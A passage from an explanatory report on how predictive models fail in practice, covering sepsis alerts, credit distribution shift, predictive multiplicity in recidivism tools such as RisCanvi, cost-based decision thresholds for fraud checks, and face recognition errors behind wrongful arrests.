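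The headline figures also depend on how researchers define sepsis and count predictions. With the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions. For predictions over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and high-risk patients are harder to identify.

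The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of counting these scores. The usual method, which gave 0.86, takes one score per hospital stay. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else, the highest score of the whole stay, so the two groups aren't really comparable. The method also ignores false alarms outside those eight hours.

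When the researchers instead tested hourly predictions of whether sepsis would develop within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, but muting them for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later true one. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 for eight-hour predictions after retraining the model locally. They also combined the predictions differently, so the gap doesn't show how much retraining helps.

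None of these three studies measured whether the model saved lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts, but they warn that the result may be biased because staff began to detect milder cases.

### Credit records

Independent tests of lenders' own models are harder to find, but researchers have tested many models on public credit data. *TabFSBench* (2025) compared 24 models as a growing share of the input columns shifted. The average AUROC fell by 1.4% when 5% of the columns shifted and by 4.1% when 25% did. At 25%, one model's AUROC fell by 14.1% while a few others improved slightly, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any one model will perform.

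A good result on one task does not guarantee good results on others. Loza and colleagues found that Mitra, one of the pre-trained models they tested, was competitive at predicting who votes but had the largest losses on home-equity credit and childhood lead exposure.

Those losses still look far smaller than the drop in accuracy of more than 22 percentage points that Gardner and colleagues found on the same home-equity task. The two groups tested different models, but the choice of measure probably also explains part of the difference. AUROC depends only on how well a model ranks people. If a lender moves to a riskier group of borrowers, the model may still rank them well while its threshold is wrong for nearly all of them. A lender that reported only AUROC could miss the problem.

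### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants will learn which of the 600 repaid, but not which of the other 400 would have. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes enter the data. The lender wants to know P(y|x), the probability of repayment outcome y for an applicant with characteristics x, but its records only let it estimate P(y|x, approved).

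The people a model is used on can be very different from the people in its training data. Suppose a lender refuses nearly everyone who has been in a job for less than a year, but makes exceptions for applicants whom a loan officer knows to have savings. If the data doesn't include savings, a model trained on the lender's past loans may rate people in new jobs as safe borrowers. If the lender makes no exceptions, it will have no evidence of whether its caution was justified. In both cases, testing the model on past borrowers would not reveal the problem.

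A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. If a lender refuses an applicant, she can't build a record of repayment, so her next application may look just as risky. Nolte and colleagues list such loops among the causes of distribution shift.

Hospital records can make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. Under the definition in the four-system study, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient also has organ failure for another reason, the records will show sepsis and the alert will look correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats will never count as a case, so if the model misses her, that won't be counted as an error.

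The researchers acknowledged that alerts could have inflated the model's accuracy. They thought the effect was probably small because sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Running a model without showing its alerts to clinicians avoids this problem, though not the problem of the untreated patients. The four health systems couldn't do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

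A lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and track whether they repay. This is the most direct way to get the missing data, but some of the loans will fail, which costs the lender money and can leave borrowers in debt. DWP's control group is a cheaper version of the same idea that lets DWP learn about cases the model would not have selected.

### Testing and recalibrating locally

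External validation tests a model at an institution that didn't supply its training data, and local validation tests it at the institution that intends to use it. The Epic studies are strong evidence for doing both. To reach 60% sensitivity, the second version needed a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. If the first health system had used the threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases.

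A local test can still miss people for whom the model produces no usable score. The second version is unreliable in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Local results also go out of date, so a hospital needs to keep monitoring them.

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match local outcomes. If the only change is label shift, the hospital doesn't have to retrain the model. It can multiply the odds by a correction that follows from Bayes' rule:

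new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

In the four-system study, the share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If a well-calibrated model from the system with the highest rate gave a patient a 20% risk, the same patient's risk at the system with the lowest rate would be about 7%.

This works only if patients with sepsis look alike in both places, and they probably didn't. At one health system, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at another, and sepsis that starts later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. Recalibration also can't fix a model that relies on a shortcut. Rescaling every score leaves the patients in the same order, so a model that ranked them badly still will.

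### The worst-off group

Average results from a local test can hide a model's poor performance for one group. Tuttle and colleagues found that a sepsis model performed similarly across racial groups but not across ages. The AUROC was 0.86 overall and 0.75 for patients over 69, and the model would have raised a false alarm for about a third of the older patients who didn't develop sepsis.

Epic has a separate sepsis model for children. Researchers tested it on 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York. It identified 36% of children with sepsis, but only 22% of Black children with sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. There were only 189 cases in total, so the figure for any one group is uncertain, and the lowest may be partly due to chance. This is a good reason to report the number of cases next to the percentage.

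### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training finds the model settings θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. A group that makes up 5% of the data contributes only 5% of that average, so the model can do badly on it at little cost. Distributionally robust training minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set instead:

min over θ of [ max over Q in B of E_Q[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] ]

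Here f_θ(x) is the model's prediction, B is the set of distributions that the developer wants protection against, and E_Q is the average over people from the distribution Q. (Mathematicians write "sup" instead of "max" because the worst case may be a limit that no single distribution reaches.) In the most common version, B contains every mixture of some known groups. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training therefore minimises the highest average loss of any group.

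For example, suppose one group makes up 90% of applicants and another 10%. Model A is wrong for 5% of the large group and 40% of the small one, or 8.5% overall. Model B is wrong for 10% and 15%, or 10.5% overall. Judged by error rates, ordinary training would select A and robust training would select B. If the small group grew to more than a sixth of applicants, B would also have the lower average error rate. Until then, robust training leads to more mistakes in total but fewer for the small group.

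The evidence on whether robust training works in practice is mixed. The preprint *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* proposes a new robust method in two versions and compares it with ordinary models and earlier robust methods. The table below includes XGBoost, a widely used ordinary model, and five earlier robust methods. None of the robust methods requires data on which group each person belongs to. The first two columns cover five datasets, including ones on income, credit default and bank marketing. The third covers income predictions for a US state other than the one the training data came from.

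| Method | Mean group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ordinary) | 72.9% | 46.0% | 64.3% |
| EIIL | 68.1% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| BPA | 62.0% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| SPARE | 70.0% | 52.0% | 63.4% |
| LSR | 70.8% | 51.7% | 65.2% |
| GEORGE | 72.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| New method (two versions) | 79.3%, 79.1% | 72.6%, 69.3% | 68.3%, 71.9% |

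Four of the five earlier methods did better than XGBoost for the worst group across the five datasets, but all five had a lower mean than XGBoost. When the state changed, only LSR still did better than XGBoost for the worst group, and by less than a percentage point. An agency that picked an established robust method therefore could not have been sure of doing better than with ordinary training.

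The new method did better on average in both settings. For a more direct comparison, the researchers adjusted the same small part of one pre-trained model in two ways. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3% with ordinary training and 72.6% with robust training. This is strong evidence that the training objective caused the difference, at least on these datasets.

One reason for caution is that the researchers tested their own method and took the results for EIIL and LSR from an earlier paper. They also defined groups by combining a personal attribute with the outcome, for example women who defaulted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting the rarer outcome more often, which a lender could also do by lowering an ordinary model's threshold. For incomes within Massachusetts, XGBoost did better than the new method, reaching 76.4% for the worst group, compared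 with 70.9% and 72.8% for the new method's two versions.

Robust training also depends on the choice of B, the set of data distributions the model is trained to handle. If B contains only mixtures of existing groups, the model is protected against a change in their proportions but not against a recession that alters the risk within every group. A developer can enlarge B to cover more possibilities, but training must then account for conditions that may never occur, which usually worsens the model's performance in ordinary ones.

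## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

A developer usually deploys one model, but the same training data can often produce many models that perform about equally well. Two of them can have the same accuracy and still give one person opposite results, because they make mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A person's outcome may therefore depend on an accident of how the developer trained the model rather than on anything about her.

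### Near-best models and self-consistency

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small abstract example, adapted here to reoffending. Suppose 100 former prisoners fall into four groups of 25, according to whether they have characteristic A and whether they have characteristic B. Everyone with exactly one of the two reoffends, and nobody else does. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can't classify all four groups correctly. The best linear models get three groups right, for an accuracy of 75%. There are four such models, each wrong about a different group, so any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 people. Each person gets a wrong result from one of the four, and the developer can't use accuracy to choose between them.

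The collection of near-best models is the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. In symbols:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h\*) + ε }

Here H is the class of models that the developer considers, L(h) is the error rate of model h, h\* is the model with the lowest error rate, and ε is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 32.7% of people and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in H with an error rate up to 33.7%. The tolerance is there because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new cases.

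Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced a measure called self-consistency. It is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set of comparable models agree about a given person. Suppose 7 of 10 models rate her as low risk and 3 rate her as high risk. Ten models form 45 pairs. The 7 models form 21 agreeing pairs and the 3 models form another 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree and her self-consistency is 0.53. For B models, of which B₀ give one result and B₁ give the other, the formula is:

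self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

The value is 1 if all the models agree. With many models, it can't fall much below 0.5, which corresponds to an even split. A result with a high value can still be wrong, because all the models may make the same mistake.

### Early measurements

Marx and colleagues measured predictive multiplicity in eight US datasets about reoffending and missed court dates. One dataset covers people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. For 44% of them, at least one linear model within a percentage point of the best model's accuracy made a different prediction. Across the eight datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. Switching from the best model to one particular alternative would have changed the predictions for 17% of the people in the COMPAS dataset.

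The choice of model also affected some groups more than others, though not always the same ones. When Marx and colleagues predicted violent reoffending, near-best models conflicted about 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead measured changes in predicted probabilities of rearrest. By that measure, the choice of model affected 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans. An agency therefore can't assume which group in its own data is most affected.

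Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, each on a different random sample of the COMPAS training records. About half of the people they tested had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models made a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly. The pattern was nearly the same in both racial groups they compared, and the models' error rates also differed little between the groups. A standard fairness check would therefore have passed these models without revealing how often they disagreed about individuals.

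The amount of disagreement researchers find depends heavily on how they look for alternative models. Marx and colleagues used an optimisation method that searches all linear models for any that would change a result. When they instead generated 1,100 models with ordinary software, varying only two settings, the 44% fell to 10% and the 17% to 7%. Training a batch of models can reveal multiplicity, but finding little disagreement in the batch doesn't rule it out.

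### How small changes alter individual results

Trivial differences in training can make models disagree about the same image. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained models to classify five types of medical image. For each image type and model design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images on which at least two copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

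Choosing the copy with the best test score would not have solved the problem. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiment, a statistical test could distinguish only two from the best copy of the same design. Copies that did well on the data used for selection often did worse on the final test data. Switching to a more accurate design helped more. On breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with unanimous results rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network hardly changed accuracy, but 5.2% of images moved between unanimous and contested. An upgrade can therefore change which patients get arbitrary results without changing the overall amount of arbitrariness.

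Models can also disagree about a person because the outcomes they were trained on are partly due to chance. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying may default, and the training data will record only the default. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) estimate this effect by training a model, using its probabilities to redraw everyone's outcomes at random, and training again on the redrawn data. They repeat this many times and measure how much each person's prediction varies. They expect the most variation for people whose true chances are near even and for people with few similar cases in the data. The method is rough because it relies on the first model's probabilities being about right.

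Routine data cleaning can also affect how often models disagree. In Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi's *Data as a Lever* (2026), the share of people with conflicting income predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how the researchers filled in missing values. They had designed some of the methods to raise or lower disagreement, so the range doesn't show how much this choice usually matters.

### The RisCanvi study

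Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as education level and age at first offence, to assign a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Staff consider this level in assessments that inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built a dataset of 17,542 releases from these prisons between 2010 and 2019 to study how much the choice of model matters.

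They first had to establish who had reoffended. A return to prison doesn't prove this, because a court may imprison someone for a crime that predates the earlier sentence. With researchers from the Catalan justice department, they wrote an algorithm that applies the legal rules and looks for a new crime that was committed within five years of release and led to prison. They trained models on releases up to 2018 and tested them on the 1,881 releases of 2019.

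The models are simple scoring systems with whole-number weights. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower a prisoner's score and that progress in rehabilitation never raise it. They then looked for the models with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, considering only models within one percentage point of the best they had found. Ten searches from different random starting points produced 78 comparable models.

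On average, two of these models agreed on 91% of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the remaining people had scores close to the threshold, and two models agreed on about 70% of them on average (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%). But the models' weights varied widely, so they often reached the same result for different reasons. This matters to a prisoner who wants to know what would lower her score, because the answer may change if the prison replaces the model.

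Equal accuracy alone does not guarantee this much agreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about her, so total disagreement is highest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. With 78 models each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of single models in this study, average agreement could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, and comparing the models with each other can't reveal those shared mistakes.

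### Why the disagreement was milder than on COMPAS

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements explain part of the difference from earlier work. Marx and colleagues accepted any linear model that was accurate enough, whereas the RisCanvi models also had to treat groups similarly, and their predictions had to change in a sensible direction with a prisoner's record. Fewer models meet all these conditions. Cooper and colleagues also trained each model on a different sample of records, while the 78 RisCanvi models were all trained on the same data.

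The choice of measure makes the difference look larger than it is. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, but the 44% for COMPAS counts everyone whose result would change under at least one near-best model. The closest RisCanvi equivalent to the 44% is the 30% of people without a unanimous result. That 30% may be too low, because it covers only the 78 models that the searches found. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they didn't establish whether another acceptable model would change a particular prisoner's result.

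### Ways to resolve a disagreement

An ensemble combines several models, for example by majority vote. In the example of the 100 former prisoners, each model is only 75% accurate, but for every group three of the four are right, so a majority vote gets everyone right. Real gains are usually smaller because real models share many of their errors. An ensemble is also harder to explain than a single scoring system, and a vote of 40 to 38 is still nearly arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues and Lockfisch and colleagues therefore combine ensembles with abstention, in which the system passes contested cases to another process, such as human review, instead of deciding them.

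Another option is to pick a model at random for each person. This stops one model's quirks from deciding every case, but Singh and Castillo cite research showing that the people involved often dislike it.

Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the comparable models assigns. A prisoner therefore counts as high risk only if all 78 models rate her as high risk. They base the policy on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. The table compares the results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a method classifies correctly.

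| Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| Single scoring model (average of ten) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with a single scoring model, the lowest-risk policy would have wrongly rated about 200 fewer people as high risk and missed about 77 more who went on to reoffend. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one weighs extra time in prison against the harm further crimes do to other people.

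The researchers defend the lowest-risk policy partly on the grounds that it misses far fewer reoffenders than the current tool. However, the current tool also rates far fewer people as high risk. The policy is lenient compared with other new models, but replacing the current tool with it would increase false positives from about 70 to about 370.

It also isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from consulting many models, because the single models in the table differed in another way too: they had not gone through the search for smaller group differences. Around 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after the more recent releases. They give this gap as one reason why choosing the lowest score worked well. Choosing the lowest score had better balanced accuracy than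 ensembles, random choice or choosing the highest score, but the alternatives the researchers list don't include using one model with a higher threshold. That would also have reduced false positives and increased false negatives, and been simpler.

The policy also becomes more lenient as the set grows, since adding a model can lower someone's minimum score but never raise it. Whoever decides how many models to include is therefore also deciding how many prisoners to rate as high risk.

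### Whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone

Marx and colleagues argue that people whose results depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. An official who tells a prisoner that the evidence shows she is high risk omits relevant information if an equally good model rates her low risk. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they can't discover the disagreement themselves. Singh and Castillo describe the lowest-risk policy as a built-in appeal that gives prisoners the result they would have won by objecting successfully.

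But any threshold separates people who are nearly alike, and someone near it has no obvious right to the more lenient of two models. Ganesh and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Gur-Arieh and Lee that consistency matters more when a question is factual or there is only one decision-maker, even if the choice of model is arbitrary. Using a single model at least holds everyone to the same standard. Singh and Castillo accept that their policy evaluates different prisoners with different models, although one could reply that taking the lowest score is a rule that applies equally to all.

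The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness offers some support for random choice. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, he holds that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan object that job candidates differ in merit, so fairness may require hiring the best. That objection is weaker for people near the threshold, where comparable models give conflicting answers about who has the stronger claim. But a lottery is a way to distribute something scarce, and a prison service has less reason to draw lots if it can give the benefit of the doubt to every prisoner who gets conflicting results. The complaint of arbitrariness is therefore most convincing where a wrong result amounts to punishment and a favourable one doesn't deprive someone else of a place.

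### The same rejection everywhere

If every organisation uses the same model, the disagreement disappears, but an applicant can no longer get a different answer elsewhere. Suppose each of three lenders has a 30% chance of refusing a borrower. The chance that all three refuse is 2.7% if their decisions are independent and 30% if they share one model.

The best evidence on this comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models from the vendor pymetrics in use at more than one employer, so anyone rejected by one of these employers was certain to be rejected by any other that used the same model. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, but different pymetrics models also tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position independently rejected the average share of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%.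 One likely cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every application in that period.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The difference could come from shared models, but it could also come from applicants' ability. The economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the weakest ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not separate the two explanations.

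Another test ran 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 pymetrics models to see whether any applicant would fail them all. None did, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. The people who were rejected everywhere they applied could therefore have passed somewhere else, but they would have had to know where to apply. The data cover a single hiring vendor and don't show whether lenders that share a credit model produce the same pattern.

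Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, argues that the people a shared system excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She proposes that individual firms add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, any system leaves out the same number of people. They also doubt that a shared model would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent model would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They think a shared model might even make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

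Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate public one. Each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they can make worse hires than if both had used their private ones, because two independent assessments contain more information than one. A shared ensemble of all the private algorithms could recover that information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether building one would be feasible.

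## From score to decision: thresholds, rare events and abstention

A model's score affects people only when an agency acts on it. Whether that action is justified depends on how common the target outcome is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and neither is a property of the model.

### A fraud check with a 1% base rate

A fictional agency pays a benefit to 100,000 people, 1% of whom claim it fraudulently. It checks for fraud with a learned model that flags 90% of the fraudulent recipients and 5% of the honest ones.

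| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged people, or 15%, are guilty. The 5% error rate sounds low, but it applies to 99 times as many people as the 90% detection rate does. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of fraud after a flag = odds before × (share of fraudulent flagged ÷ share of honest flagged)

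= 1/99 × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 18/99, or a probability of 15%

A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that a person is dishonest by 18. But those odds were so low to begin with that the flagged person is still probably honest.

A change in how employers report wages could make ordinary pay look like undeclared income. If this doubles the false-positive rate to 10%, the check flags 9,900 honest people, and the share of flagged people who are guilty falls to 900 out of 10,800, or about 8%. Accuracy falls only from 95% to 90%, although twice as many honest people are flagged. Accuracy is a bad guide here in any case, because a check that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

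The agency may not know the base rate either. If it were as unsure as DWP is about benefit advances, and could only estimate that between 0% and 7.5% of recipients are fraudulent, the share of people flagged by the same check who are fraudulent could be anywhere from 0% to 59%.

Flags for rare events can still be reliable if the false-positive rate is low enough. Western Australia Police scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial of live face recognition and reported 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The published error rate of 0.0009% is the share of all scanned faces that were wrongly flagged. The share of alerts that were wrong, which matters more to someone an officer stops, was 3.8%.

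### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose the model gives a recipient a probability p of fraud, and the agency must decide whether to cut off her benefit. Let C_FP be the cost of cutting off an honest person and C_FN the cost of continuing to pay a fraudulent one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Cutting her off is a mistake only if she is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving her alone is p × C_FN. Cutting her off is the cheaper option when

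(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful cut is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The flagged recipients have an average fraud probability of 15%, far below that threshold. Cutting off everyone flagged would be justified only if the check caught the same 900 frauds while wrongly flagging no more than 225 honest people, a false-positive rate of 0.23%.

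Each possible action has its own threshold. If asking an honest person for a payslip is a tenth as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for asking is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. A 15% chance of fraud is enough to ask for a payslip but not enough to stop a payment.

The costs in the formula are a political choice, because no dataset contains them. The agency can estimate how much money it loses to fraud, but the harm to a recipient from a wrongful cut, such as missed rent or hunger, doesn't appear in its budget. If the agency counted only its own expenses and treated a wrongful cut as a quarter as costly as a missed fraud, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With the same model and data, many more honest people would lose their income. A default threshold of 0.5 is also a choice, since it is correct only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

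A single ratio also hides differences between people, since a month without benefits is worse for someone with no savings. Anyone who thinks people have a right to the benefits they qualify for may reject the calculation altogether, because it allows enough missed fraud to outweigh one person's loss.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula works only if p is calibrated. Suppose 100 recipients each get a score of 0.9. If 90 of them are fraudulent, cutting them all off does 10 × 4 = 40 units of harm and leaving them alone does 90, so cutting them off is right. If only 60 are fraudulent, cutting them off does 40 × 4 = 160 units of harm and leaving them alone does 60. Because the scores are the same, the agency would cut everyone off in both cases, and in the second it would do far more harm than good.

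A model's training sample can make its scores overstate the probability of fraud. Because fraud is rare, a developer may train the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. If only 1% of real cases are fraudulent and the developer doesn't correct for this, a score of 0.99 corresponds to only an even chance of fraud. Recalibration can fix the scores, but it requires reliable data on outcomes, and an agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates.

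Other scores are not probabilities, such as the similarity scores that face recognition software gives to pairs of photos, on scales that differ between products. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the scores that several algorithms gave two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms gave scores of 6,803.72 and 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 2,521, which was a failed match. To interpret a score, one needs to know how often the same algorithm would score photos of two different people that high.

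A casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, reportedly matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer with "100 percent certainty". A police officer arrested him in September 2023 even though he was carrying several identity documents that did not match the banned customer's name. The officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports.

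### Why a large gallery always has a nearest match

When police have a photo of an unknown suspect, face recognition software compares it with every photo in a gallery, such as a database of past arrest photos, and ranks the results by similarity. Grother describes two ways to use the ranking. For investigations, the software can return a fixed number of candidates with no threshold. In his example, a reviewer looks at all eight candidates, whose scores range from 3.142 down to 0.016. The software can instead return only candidates who score above a threshold, and a threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top candidate.

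Without a threshold, every search produces candidates, because some face in the gallery is always the most similar. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all of them are innocent of the crime. A larger gallery makes it likelier that the culprit is there, but it also contains more lookalikes. If the software would wrongly match two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 12 million photos would produce about 12 false matches on average. To limit false matches to 0.3% of searches, the rate per comparison would have to be about one in 4 billion. (This treats comparisons as independent, which they aren't, since relatives look alike.)

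NIST measures both kinds of error. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return a candidate scoring above the threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them. Developers compete for the best results, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in most of the scenarios, including every type of mugshot search.

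Grother says that a police face recognition search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the gallery contains a photo of the person that isn't too old, and the search image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used webcam images, side views and press photographs as well as mugshots. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones.

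These error rates cover only the software. They don't include how often the culprit is missing from a force's gallery, which plays the same role as the base rate in the fraud check, or what officers do with the candidates. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between different people, so an officer who searches with a blurry photo may get a confident-looking false match as well as miss the right person.

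The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. For one algorithm in Grother's slides, the false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa.

### The dispute over the UK police threshold

UK police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, in independent tests, the search software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if the photos searched included that person. It was also more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups. At certain settings, it produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

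Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, and they raised the match threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the chiefs reversed the decision the following month because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they aren't enough to judge whether the reduction in bias justified the harm to investigations.

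The police have a reasonable defence under the cost formula. If a false candidate leads only to a trained operator glancing at a photo and rejecting it, C_FP is small and a low threshold makes sense, as it does for requesting a payslip. The Home Office says that trained users and investigating officers review all potential matches, and that it has bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

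This defence depends on officers treating a match as no more than a lead. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not understand that a search result is intelligence rather than evidence (UA.News, *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*). Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says forces were not recording how they used the technology. If a false candidate can lead to an arrest, C_FP is much larger and the low threshold is much harder to justify.

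### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The highest overall count found in 2026 reporting is at least 16 wrongful arrests in the US after a face recognition match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policy organisation, gave this figure in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) named 14 people in April. Two years earlier, the ACLU's lawyers had counted seven, according to *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024).

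Part of that increase comes from cases discovered late, such as that of Kimberlee Williams, one of the 14, whom police arrested in 2021. The real number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used face recognition, and some people never learn that it contributed to their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database. These counts can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many searches US police carry out. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that most of the known victims are Black.

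The case of Angela Lipps shows that two police departments can act differently on the same match. This account comes largely from her lawsuit and has not yet been tested in court. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photo from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a face recognition service, which returned Lipps as a match. She lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. The photo on a fake card may not show the person who used it, so even a correct match would not have shown that Lipps was in a bank.

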